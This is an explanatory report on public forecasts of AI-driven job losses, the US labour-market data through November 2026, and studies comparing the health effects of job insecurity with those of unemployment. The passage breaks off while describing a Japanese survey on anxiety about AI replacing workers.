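# Forecasting AI job losses in public: the psychological costs and how to communicate the risk

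## The forecasts, the labour market so far, and the charge that warnings do harm

A displacement forecast is a public statement about how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will displace, which ones, or by when. Displacement means a person loses a job, or most of the paid work in it, because AI does the work instead. AI companies, independent forecasters and government officials publish such forecasts, and leaders of the AI industry disagree about whether they should. Some think they owe the public an early warning. Others say the warnings frighten people and push them into bad decisions, whether or not the losses happen.

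The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Axios reported that he and others feared firms would first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only later replace the staff they have. Amodei said the producers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought workers would be a little better off just from hearing the warning.

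Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has become the most prominent critic of such talk. In July 2026, he complained that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with predictions about unemployment, The News International reported in *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). In his view, the warnings had served their purpose and the large job cuts had not happened. In September, Ezra Klein asked him on his podcast about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang called predictions of that kind "hurtful", according to Scribner (2026) in *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*. He mentioned jobs only afterwards, saying that doom rhetoric could scare young people away from college because they would expect AI to wipe out their prospects.

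Both men have money at stake. Anthropic sells software that does office work, so a forecast that AI will soon do much of that work also advertises the product, and Amodei spoke to Axios after a day on stage promoting Claude's coding. But he also floated a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy, and could lose money if public alarm slows the building of AI or leads to tighter rules. It also wants to keep selling to China, and Huang suspects that some companies warn about China to bend regulation in their favour. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason not to accept either man's word in place of figures.

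### Four terms and one worker

A woman who answers calls and messages for an insurance company might look up policies, explain bills, correct addresses, calm angry customers and decide which disputes to pass to a colleague.

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. If AI could do seven of a call-centre worker's ten regular tasks, her occupation's exposure is 70%. That figure is not a prediction that the job will disappear. Her employer might keep her for the other three tasks, answer more calls with the same staff, or struggle for years to connect the new system to the old database.

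*Displacement* happens when a company dismisses a customer service worker, or cuts her to a few hours a week, because AI now answers the customers. If the company dismisses her because it has lost customers, that is an ordinary layoff, no matter how exposed her occupation was to AI.

*Job insecurity* is her own belief or worry, while she still has the job, that she may lose it. It need not match her exposure, and a colleague in a safer job may worry more than she does. A forecast can change her job insecurity on the day she reads it, years before any employer acts. Research links job insecurity to poorer health, so Huang's complaint is worth taking seriously whatever his motives.

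A *capability timeline* forecasts when AI will be able to do certain work. For example, it might predict that AI will be able to resolve a disputed claim without human help by 2028. Employers usually stop paying people to do the work later than that, because they first have to buy the system, test it and come to trust it. Amodei conflated the two dates in his 2025 forecast by predicting an unemployment rate from how fast he expected the technology to improve.

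### How Amodei's message moved

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". As Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei argues that AI will displace work from the lower tiers of skill upwards and may leave a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. This forecast was, if anything, bleaker than the one in his Axios interview, which described a spike in unemployment rather than a permanent condition.

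By May Amodei's tone had changed. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a press briefing in New York at which Amodei, sitting beside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, cited the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that as steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to labour, saying that when 90% of a job is automated, people spend all their time on the remaining 10%, which makes them about ten times as productive.

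If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work in every customer enquiry, one support worker can handle ten times as many enquiries, so the insurer needs its whole staff only if enquiries also increase tenfold. Demand might well grow that much for software or cheap legal advice, but it seems less likely that people will want ten times as many conversations about their insurance. Amodei also said at the same briefing that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that an economy under that much strain may not adjust smoothly. Even if total employment recovers, the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who get the new work.

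In June Amodei sounded more worried again. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarised a policy essay in which he wrote that large and lasting job loss may be intrinsic to a technology that copies human cognition so broadly. He wrote more about what governments should do than about the size of the loss. He proposed that they collect better labour-market data, insure the wages of people whom AI forces into worse-paid work, give tax relief to firms that keep staff, and, if demand for human labour falls permanently, pay a basic income out of taxes on AI companies and on capital gains.

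Observers have offered unflattering explanations for the softer message. Lichtenberg thought Amodei had either changed his mind because of the evidence or found the "bloodbath" framing too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. IT之家 relayed a Business Insider report that AI executives had begun talking cheerfully about shared gains because their companies were preparing to go public. The June essay fits poorly with the second explanation, since a company courting investors gains little when its chief executive proposes new taxes on it and says its product may bring permanent job loss.

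Statements since then have also varied. In September Anthropic published an economic model of the United States in 2030 with three scenarios. *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (Euronews, 2026) describes them as ranging from barely perceptible change to an economy growing 15% a year while nearly a fifth of office workers, which is well under a fifth of all workers, have no job. In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated Amodei's earlier warning but replaced "half" of entry-level jobs with "some", a change that may be the newspaper's rather than his. On 7 December, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a new point, that risks to employment may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though Amodei opposes a pause by the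 American industry alone. *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇, added that he wants the industry to consider a global pause if each side can verify that the others comply.

Most of these claims could be true together, since AI could destroy many jobs quickly, create demand for others slowly, and still leave less work for people in the end. But a support worker who follows the headlines wouldn't see this explained. Within six months she would have read that AI is a substitute for human labour in general, that it will make her ten times as productive, and that lasting job loss may be inherent to it.

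### The labour market through November 2026

In a July 2026 essay, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in US unemployment from AI so far. The rate in June was 4.2%, which the Federal Reserve regards as about full employment, and there was roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person.

National averages can hide rising unemployment in particular occupations, so McCrory and a colleague, Maxim Massenkoff, also compared workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with all other workers. A general downturn would raise unemployment in both groups, while displacement by AI should raise it faster in the first. In the newest official data, unemployment still had not risen faster in the first group.

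Lichtenberg reports that McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue, and people with more expertise get better results from it and recover better when it goes wrong. 新智元, in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), adds that job advertisements for software engineers, who are among the most exposed workers, have been recovering since May 2025, faster than the average for other jobs.

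McCrory concedes one exception, which is that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs has weakened over the past year. Research at Stanford found the same. He doubts that AI is the only cause, because since 2022 the United States has gone through its largest labour-market cooling on record outside a recession, and beginners suffer first when firms neither hire nor fire much. That is a fair point, but Amodei's account of displacement begins with firms that stop recruiting juniors, and McCrory's comparison would be slow to show this. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job in customer support is not counted as an unemployed support worker.

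McCrory also qualified his conclusion. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, at least not because of AI, and he allowed that AI that automates innovation could change this. His forecast ends in July 2027, while Amodei's runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The data are evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, but they don't yet cover the rest of it, and neither does Huang's remark that the big cuts have not happened.

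Unemployment has fallen a little since McCrory wrote. It was 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0% in November, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate fell in November although employers shed 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by some 178,000. People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so the rate could fall even if large numbers of displaced workers were giving up. The economist Guy Berger doesn't think this is happening. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) calculates the rate at 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, and notes that the share of people of prime working age who have a job held steady at 80.7%. That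 share should drop if people in mid-career were giving up. If unemployment reached 10%, about ten million more Americans would be out of work than now.

### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

The numbers that reach the headlines come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. It tallies the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. The trade magazine Human Resources Director (2026), in *AI job cuts near 21,000*, reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total, and for 142,393 in the year to date, or 21%. That year-to-date total was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025. Over the same period, announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

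These counts rely on companies' own explanations, and nobody checks whether AI now does the work of the people who left. Companies have a reason to say it does, since investors would rather hear about automation than about weak sales. A company may also cut staff to pay for its spending on AI, rather than because AI is doing their jobs. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that her firm does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data.

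The monthly figures also vary too much to be a measure of AI's ability to replace workers. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and nearly seventeen times as many in November. The annual totals for 2025 imply just 142 in December of that year. The November rise came from a different set of employers, including insurers and makers of consumer goods, announcing cuts and citing AI, rather than from a sudden improvement in the technology. Some of the plans extend years ahead, and announced cuts do not always lead to lost jobs. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

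The count can also be too low. An insurer that doesn't replace support staff who resign may announce no cuts and add nothing to the count, though AI may have taken over every one of those posts. No one can tell from the count alone whether it is too high or too low. Even at face value, this year's 142,393 is less than 0.1 per cent of the American labour force.

### False alarm and complacency

Anyone who publishes a forecast on this evidence can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning of a loss that does not come, or comes later than stated. Suppose the support worker reads that her job will be gone in two years. She sleeps badly, turns down a mortgage she could have afforded and pays for a course in a field she dislikes. Five years later, the insurer still employs her. Even if it dismisses her in the sixth year, the warning was a false alarm for her, because she planned around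 the two-year date.

*Complacency* is failing to prepare for a real risk because someone played it down or hid it, or because the people at risk did not believe it. In that case, she reads that unemployment is 4% and that the frightening predictions have not come true, and both are correct today. She leaves her savings as they are and puts off retraining. She learns that she is being replaced only when the company finishes testing its new system and sends her a dismissal letter.

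## Does expecting to lose a job harm health as much as losing it?

The harm a false alarm does depends partly on how worry affects people who never lose their jobs. An *anticipation effect* is a change in health or behaviour caused by expecting to lose a job, whether or not the loss happens. If the support worker sleeps badly from worry for two years but the insurer keeps her on, her lost sleep is an anticipation effect. Some researchers claim that fearing for a job damages health as much as losing it. If they are right, a frightening forecast can do people much more harm than a few bad nights.

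The main support for the claim that expecting to lose a job harms health as much as losing it comes from a systematic review. *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job* (Kim and von dem Knesebeck, 2015) concluded that job insecurity "can pose a comparable threat to health".

### Sixteen significant results each

Kim and von dem Knesebeck searched three medical and psychological databases and kept only studies that measured both job insecurity and unemployment in the same sample, because differences between countries or questionnaires would otherwise distort the comparison. Thirteen studies qualified, with 91,085 participants in total. The reviewers drew 24 comparisons from nine of these studies. Insecurity and unemployment each had a statistically significant association with the health measure in 16 of the 24.

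An association is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large in a sample of that size, so even a weak association can be significant if the sample is big enough. Suppose a large survey finds that worried workers score one point worse than secure workers on a distress scale, and unemployed people score five points worse. Both differences are significant, so a count of significant associations would be one for worry and one for unemployment. After a hundred more surveys with the same result, the count would be 101 for each, but the difference for unemployed people would still be five times as large.

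The count also gives every outcome the same weight, whether joint pain or death. Insecurity and unemployment were both significantly associated with the outcome in 13 comparisons. Insecurity alone was significant in three, for fatigue, stomach trouble and joint pain, all from one survey of 420 young Germans by Berth and colleagues. Unemployment alone was significant in another three, including one for death.

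Most of the comparisons come from weak designs. Four German surveys that questioned people only once supply 16 of the 24 comparisons and 14 of the 16 significant results for job insecurity. Such surveys cannot show whether worry made people ill or illness made them worry. They also cannot show whether unemployment made people ill, because sick people are more likely to lose their jobs. In the eight comparisons from studies that followed people over time, insecurity was significant in two and unemployment in four.

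In two-thirds of the comparisons, "unemployment" means having lost a job at some point in the past, so someone who was out of work for three months and then found a better job counts as unemployed. This probably makes unemployment look less harmful than it is. The reviewers note stronger associations for people who were out of work at the time of the study or had been out of work for longer.

### The sizes of the effects

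Kim and von dem Knesebeck listed the size of each association but did not average them, because the studies differed too much in design, measures and length. The table gives one or two results from each of eight studies that followed people over time, with "ns" for results that were not significant. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds of an outcome are the same in two groups, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as high in one group as in the other. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which the outcome occurs in the same way.

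| Study and sample | Outcome | Job insecurity | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 2013, Britain | Distress score (higher is worse) | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| Green 2011, Australian men | Mental health score (lower is worse) | −5.1 | −8.0 |
| Green 2011, Australian women | Mental health score (lower is worse) | −3.1 | −8.4 |
| Mandal 2011, older Americans | Depressive symptoms | −0.04 (ns) | 0.33 |
| Mäkikangas 2011, Finnish managers | Job-related well-being, odds ratio | 6.3 | 4.9 |
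| Ferrie 1997, male British civil servants | Average distress score | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Amick 2002, United States | Death, odds ratio | 0.95 (ns) | 2.26 |
| Perlman 2009, Russian men | Death, hazard ratio | 0.99 (ns) | 1.39 |
| Levenstein 2001, American men | High blood pressure, odds ratio | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The two largest studies of mental health are Flint's, with 10,494 people, and Green's, with 13,969. In Flint's data, unemployment had twice the effect of insecurity. In Green's, it had about one and a half times the effect for men and more than two and a half times for women. Insecurity looks slightly worse than job loss among the Finnish managers and the British civil servants, but those groups were small, with 1,035 managers and 666 civil servants, and the researchers kept track of only 39% of the managers. Four more comparisons come from Burgard and colleagues, who followed two groups of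 Americans. Neither insecurity nor job loss had a significant effect in any of them.

Unemployment and job insecurity differ most clearly in their links to mortality. Amick and colleagues followed 25,413 American workers for up to 24 years and found that unemployment was associated with more than twice the odds of dying, while insecurity made no detectable difference. Among Russian men, Perlman and Bobak also found higher mortality with unemployment but not with insecurity. Neither had a significant effect on Russian women's mortality. Poor health can lead people to lose their jobs, so unemployment may not have caused all of the extra deaths. But nothing in the review suggests that worrying about losing a job raises mortality nearly as much as unemployment does.

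Job insecurity was linked to somatic symptoms (bodily complaints such as stomach trouble and pain) more often than unemployment was. In the review's table, insecurity had a significant association in four of five comparisons and unemployment in two (the review's text gives three and one). But four of the five comparisons come from the survey of 420 young Germans. In the fifth, from Zenger's survey of 2,504 people, the association with unemployment was weaker or stronger than the one with insecurity depending on how the researchers measured unemployment. For high blood pressure, which doesn't depend on people reporting how they feel, unemployment had the larger association among men, and neither had an association among women.

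In 2016 the same reviewers did pool results, but only for depressive symptoms. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* (Hannerz, Burr and colleagues, 2022) gives the pooled odds ratios as 1.29 for insecurity, from six cohort studies, and 1.19 for unemployment, from fourteen. These figures can't show which is worse, because the margin of error for insecurity (1.06 to 1.57) contains the whole range for unemployment (1.11 to 1.28). The studies of insecurity also compared worried employees with secure ones, while those of unemployment compared people without jobs with all employees, including the worried ones. If worry harms health, this makes unemployment look less harmful than it would in a comparison with secure workers.

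Hannerz and colleagues' own study is better evidence that the two harms are close. They used Danish registers to follow 10,265 workers on fixed-term contracts and 7,926 unemployed people for up to five years, excluding anyone who had recently had psychiatric treatment. The two groups began taking psychiatric drugs at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.98, although the researchers had expected the unemployed to do worse. They had published their analysis plan before linking the data, so they could not have picked the analysis that gave the most striking result. But being on a temporary contract doesn't mean someone is worried about unemployment. In a separate Danish sample, only 31% of fixed-term workers were, compared with 16% of permanent staff. The researchers also recorded each person's employment status only once, and anyone who changed status during the follow-up would have made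 the groups more alike.

### An odds ratio of 105

Some studies of threatened workers report far larger harms than any in the table. A 2012 Greek law provided for suspending almost 2,000 civil servants, who would move to other posts on 75% of their pay and might later be dismissed. *Consequences of Job Insecurity on the Psychological and Physical Health* (Nella, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2015) compares 36 university administrators on the suspension list, interviewed two months after the announcement, with 36 colleagues who were not on it and 28 hospital administrators.

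On a standard questionnaire, 35 of the 36 threatened workers met the cut-off for an anxiety disorder, as did 16 of the other 64. The odds were therefore 35 to 1 in the threatened group and 16 to 48, or one third, in the comparison group, which gives an odds ratio of 105. If one more threatened worker had scored below the cut-off, the odds would have been 34 to 2 and the ratio 51. The study's margin of error is wide, from 13 to 829, because one person's score can change the ratio this much. The odds ratio also makes the difference sound larger than the percentages do, since 97% is only about four times 25%. For depression, the odds ratio was 192, with a margin of error from 35 to 1,047.

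The study has other problems besides its small sample. The researchers emailed an invitation that explained the study's topic, and 37% of the threatened staff took part. Those who felt worst had the most reason to accept. Nobody had measured the threatened staff's health before the announcement, and only two of the 36 had a university-level education, compared with 24 of the 64 people in the comparison groups. People on a dismissal list during a national crisis were plausibly doing badly, but the study had no unemployed group, so a ratio of 105 can't support the claim that waiting to lose a job is worse than losing it.

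### Comparing people with themselves

Following the same people for years gives better evidence. Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025), in *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity*, used a German survey that asks people every year how concerned they are about their job security, and every second year how healthy they are. They analysed data from 2002 to 2020 on 12,624 people who each stayed in the survey for at least nine years. They classed anyone with a job who was "very" or "somewhat" concerned as insecure.

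They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each person's health in worried years with the same person's health in other years. Leaving out age, unemployment and other controls, it looks like this:

health = personal baseline + (b₁ × worried now) + (b₂ × worried years so far) + (b₃ × worried years so far, squared)

"Worried now" is 1 if the person is worried and 0 if not. On a mental health scale from 0 to 100, they estimated b₁ at −1.92, b₂ at −0.39 and b₃ at 0.02. Suppose the support worker starts at 70 and then worries for one year. Her score falls by about 2.3 points, to 67.7. When the worry ends, she regains the 1.92 points at once but stays about 0.4 points below where she began. This example ignores the decline in her score with age.

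People recovered some of their mental health as soon as the worry ended, but the rest of the loss lasted. The researchers looked for a slower recovery over the next three years and found no sign of one. Each further year of worry added to the lasting loss, though by less than the year before. After four years of worry, the lasting loss in mental health was 1.3 points, about what secure workers lose through four years of ageing. This is a reason to consider how long a warning keeps people worried, as well as how badly it frightens them.

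Unemployment lowered mental health by 4.62 points while it lasted, 2.4 times as much as worry did. It lowered physical health by 3.18 points, compared with 1.57 for worry. Unemployment also left the larger lasting loss. These results from Mikucka and colleagues contradict their own introduction, which cites the 2015 review as showing that insecurity harms health as severely as unemployment does.

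These changes are fairly small. A change of 1.92 points is only about an eighth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. But the average includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Health fell further among those who were very concerned, and also among people with less education.

Comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of anything about them that stays the same. If the support worker has always been a pessimist, she may report both worse health and more worry than her colleagues, and researchers using a one-off survey would wrongly attribute the difference in health to the worry. A fixed-effects model compares her more worried years with her less worried ones. She was a pessimist in both, so her pessimism cancels out. The same goes for her upbringing, her sex and any illness she has had throughout.

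This approach doesn't remove things that change at the same time as the worry. A harsh new manager might make a worker both ill and afraid for her job. Poor health could also cause the worry, since a worker whose back gives out and who can no longer sit through a shift has good reason to fear dismissal. Both problems would make the worry look more harmful than it is. On the other hand, people who stay in a survey for nine years probably have steadier lives than average, and Germany protects the unemployed better than many countries do, so workers elsewhere might suffer more.

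Not every panel study finds harm before people lose their jobs. *Job-loss and weight gain in British adults* found that people who later lost their jobs reported the same well-being as everyone else while still employed. Their well-being fell by about three points only after the loss. Many of them may not have expected to lose their jobs, which would be consistent with *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* (Miele, 2024). That study found that distress rose before a redundancy only among workers who expected it.

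### Workers who survive a layoff

Layoffs create conditions similar to an experiment that would be unethical to run, in which randomly chosen workers are made to fear for their jobs to see whether they fall ill. The workers who remain after a layoff are still employed but now have a reason to fear losing their jobs. Reverse causation is also less of a problem, since one worker's poor health rarely leads an employer to cut hundreds of jobs.

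Reichert and Tauchmann (2017), in *Workforce reduction, subjective job insecurity, and mental health*, studied private-sector employees in Germany and found that mental health got markedly worse when firms cut staff. To estimate how much harm came from worry about job loss, they divided the effect of the cuts on mental health by the effect on worry. This works only if the cuts harm mental health through worry alone. The remaining employees may also take over their former colleagues' work, and the estimate would then include harm from overwork.

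In *The Health Externalities of Downsizing*, Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer (2020) used health records to study mass layoffs in Upper Austria between 1998 and 2014. They compared workers who kept their jobs in a mass layoff with workers who would keep theirs in a mass layoff at their own firms roughly two to three years later. Both groups were survivors because workers who keep their jobs may be healthier than those who lose them. If the two groups' health had been moving in parallel, any gap that opened after the first layoff was probably due to that layoff.

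Over the next year and a half, the survivors' prescriptions rose by 2.4% and their days in hospital by 12.4%, which is only about one extra day per quarter for every 70 workers. The share in psychotherapy rose by about a fifth, but new psychiatric diagnoses did not increase, which suggests that people who already had mental health problems were hit hardest. Cancer diagnoses did not change, as one would expect over so short a time if the comparison was sound.

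Ahammer and colleagues inferred workers' fear of losing their jobs from whose health worsened most, without asking them about it. The effects were stronger where local unemployment was high and among workers whose spouses earned little, so the people with the most to lose from dismissal suffered most. Changes in pay and workload did not seem to explain the pattern. The journal version, *Health Effects of Downsizing Survival* (2025) by Winter-Ebmer, Ahammer and Grübl, keeps this conclusion.

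Other studies of layoffs are less consistent. The review *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* includes an American study that found no more depression at plants with many layoffs. It also includes a survey by Brenner and colleagues in four European countries, which found that people who kept their jobs through layoffs were less likely to have depressive symptoms than the unemployed. Relative to people who had lost a job and found another, the odds of depressive symptoms were 2.04 times as high among those who kept their jobs and 2.85 times as high among the unemployed.

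Cancelled layoffs also provide some evidence. American employers must announce large layoffs in writing and sometimes cancel them afterwards. Grunberg and colleagues found more depression and poorer physical health among workers who had received such a notice and kept their jobs than among colleagues unaffected by the layoffs. Unemployment cannot have caused the harm to these workers, because they never lost their jobs.

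### Layoff notices and birth weight

News of a layoff can also affect people who don't work for the firm. Carlson (2015), in *Fear itself*, matched 6,526 layoff notices from Alabama, New York, Texas and Washington State with 7.1 million births in the same counties. American law requires 60 days' notice of a large layoff or closure, but many employers give less, so Carlson could compare layoffs with an average of 70 days' official warning to layoffs with an average of 31. The layoffs in the two groups were about the same size, so a difference in births before the jobs were lost would suggest an effect of the news rather than of lost income.

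Before a layoff of about 500 jobs with long notice, average birth weight in the county was 15 to 20 grams lower for about four months. The risk of low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) rose by 16%. Birth weight changed little before layoffs with short notice. It was back to normal in the month of the layoff, so the drop occurred while people were waiting for the job losses.

The 20-gram drop is about 0.6% of the average baby's weight. But it is averaged over every birth in the county, including those in families the layoff could not have affected, and a few much smaller babies could account for it. Carlson's 2014 draft shows that at first more babies were born too early and too small, and that babies born later had grown too slowly in the womb.

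The draft also contains reasons for caution. The effect was clear in New York and Texas, weaker in Washington and absent in Alabama. Birth weight also dipped significantly ten months before layoffs that came with long notice, which is too early for the official notice to have caused it. Since Carlson knew only which county each mother lived in, he couldn't tell whether she or her partner worked for the firm, or whether she had heard the news. The study is good evidence that expecting job losses can do physical harm, but it doesn't measure how babies fared in the months after the jobs had gone, so it can't show whether the expectation was worse than the loss.

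### Why worry might make people ill

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, a position in society and something to do every day. Losing a job takes all of this away at once, but people who only fear losing one still have it. This may be why unemployment is worse for most people than the fear of it.

But *The Effects of Job Insecurity on Psychological Well-Being and Work Engagement* (Pires, 2025) describes two features of worry that unemployment lacks. One is unpredictability, because a person who doesn't know what will happen can't tell what to do about it. The support worker doesn't know whether to retrain, move to a cheaper flat or do nothing, whereas once she is dismissed she at least knows that she has to look for work. The other is loss of control, because her employer decides whether she keeps her job,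 and doing it well may not change that decision.

According to the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll's conservation of resources theory, people feel stress when something they value is threatened, as well as when they lose it. They may then spend time, money and energy protecting it. The support worker might become worn out from working unpaid overtime to look indispensable and taking an evening course in case that fails.

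Long periods of stress can harm the body directly, and stressed people also tend to sleep and exercise less and to smoke and drink more. In the Greek study, the threatened workers reported sleeping less and smoking more than the others, though the study's weaknesses apply to these findings too.

If helplessness is part of the harm, people who feel capable should suffer less. Pires tested this with answers from 938 people in a 2015 survey in Portugal. Workers who felt insecure about their jobs also felt less competent at them, and this accounted for part of the link between insecurity and poor well-being. Support from a supervisor helped but did not cancel the harm. People answered only once, so feeling incompetent may equally have made them feel insecure. There is better evidence in IZA World of Labor's *Health effects of job insecurity*, a research summary for policymakers. It reports that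 insecurity does less harm to people who could easily find new work, for whom losing the job would also be less serious.

### The verdict for each outcome

Unemployment harms a person's mental health about twice as much as worrying about losing a job does. The British, Australian and German panels, the largest studies to measure both in the same people, all found roughly this ratio. The Danish register study is the best evidence that the gap may be smaller. It seems fairly certain that worry does some harm of its own, because health also deteriorates among people who keep their jobs after a layoff.

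In the German panel, unemployment is again about twice as bad for physical health as worry about losing a job. The opposite result, that worry causes more aches and stomach trouble than unemployment does, depends almost entirely on one survey of 420 young people. The evidence links unemployment, but not worry, to a higher risk of death. Bad news about local jobs appears to harm newborns, but these studies did not compare that harm with the harm from the job losses themselves.

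So the claim that worrying about losing a job harms a person as much as unemployment is wrong, or at least unproven. Worry could still do more damage across a population, because many more people are worried than unemployed. In the German panel, people were worried about their jobs in 39% of the observations and unemployed in 5%. Among 100 such people, worry would lower mental health scores by a total of 39 × 1.92, or about 75 points, and unemployment by 5 × 4.62, or about 23. By this arithmetic, worry does roughly three times as much total harm to mental health as unemployment, and nearly four times as much to physical health.

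The sum assumes that the model measures cause and effect and that many small losses add up to a large one. A doctor might reasonably object that 39 people who each feel slightly worse are better off than five who become seriously depressed. The sum also leaves out deaths, and including them would make unemployment look much worse.

Most of those 39 people would worry even without forecasts, and forecasters are responsible only for the worry they add. If a forecast made five more workers in every 100 worry for a year, the total harm to mental health would be about the same as if two more in every 100 had spent that year out of work.

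## Is fear of AI already making workers ill?

The workers in the German panel feared for their jobs for many reasons, and the data end in 2020, before ChatGPT. Fear of AI could do more harm than ordinary worry about layoffs, because the support worker can't escape it by moving to another insurer that is buying the same software. It could also do less harm if most people see losing their job to AI as a distant possibility. Estimates of how many workers have this fear vary widely, mostly because surveys use different questions.

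### Between 3% and more than half

Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's surveys of American workers from 2023 to early 2026, 3 to 4% said new technology, automation or AI was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. In the first quarter of 2026, about 19% said this was very or somewhat likely. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. People can worry about losing their job even if they think it unlikely, so more workers say they are worried than say the loss is likely.

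Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. A minority with high answers pulled up this average, which is not the share of workers who expect to lose their jobs. Among those who don't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%. The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2024 New York Fed survey, in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. Over two years that comes to about 24%, so AI alone would account for most of the risk. Either fear had grown a great deal by 2026, or people give higher answers when a question names a frightening cause.

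The largest figures come from questions about other people's jobs. In the survey behind Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. But only 10% of those earning under $50,000, and 5% of high earners, thought it would replace their own job. A headline such as The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) is therefore weak evidence of how many people worry about losing their own jobs.

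Far fewer workers have actually lost a job to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a share of about 3% in a poll of 1,250 employed adults. The poll left out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another, so the true share may be higher.

### Gallup followed the same workers

Gallup questioned many of the same people in four waves of its survey, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time, much as Mikucka and colleagues did in Germany. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they did not. Their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower, their burnout was 0.18 higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

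Burnout is the closest of these to illness. An increase of 0.18 standard deviations would move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the German panel, worry lowered mental health by slightly less, an eighth of a standard deviation, though the two scales measure different things. Makridis reports nothing on depression, sleep or medical treatment.

As in the German panel, the fear may not be the cause, since an insurer that is losing customers may both frighten and overwork its support staff.

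Makridis also found that people who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as those who use it a few times a month or year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Makridis suggests that frequent users see AI take over parts of their work and begin to feel expendable unless a manager explains how the change makes them more valuable.

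Workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cares about their well-being, or that they feel respected at work, were six to seven points less likely to fear displacement. Nearly all of this difference was among frequent AI users. Frequent use was associated with more fear, but the increase was 6.8 points smaller for workers who felt most respected. For workers who felt cared for, the article reports that the increase was 11.1 points smaller, while the abstract of the underlying paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), gives "up to 9.0".

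Good managers may well calm people, but the result has other explanations. A worker whose employer values her is probably less likely to lose her job than her colleagues are, and she may know it. A worker who has heard that cuts are coming is unlikely to say her employer cares about her. Gallup also sells advice on managing and engaging staff, so it has a commercial interest in finding that managers matter.

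### Anxiety and distress in Japan

Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*, measured psychological distress directly. The team, led from Keio University, used an online survey that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and analysed 9,117 people who had a job and had used AI, either at work or privately. About half of all respondents had never used AI and were not asked the detailed questions about it.

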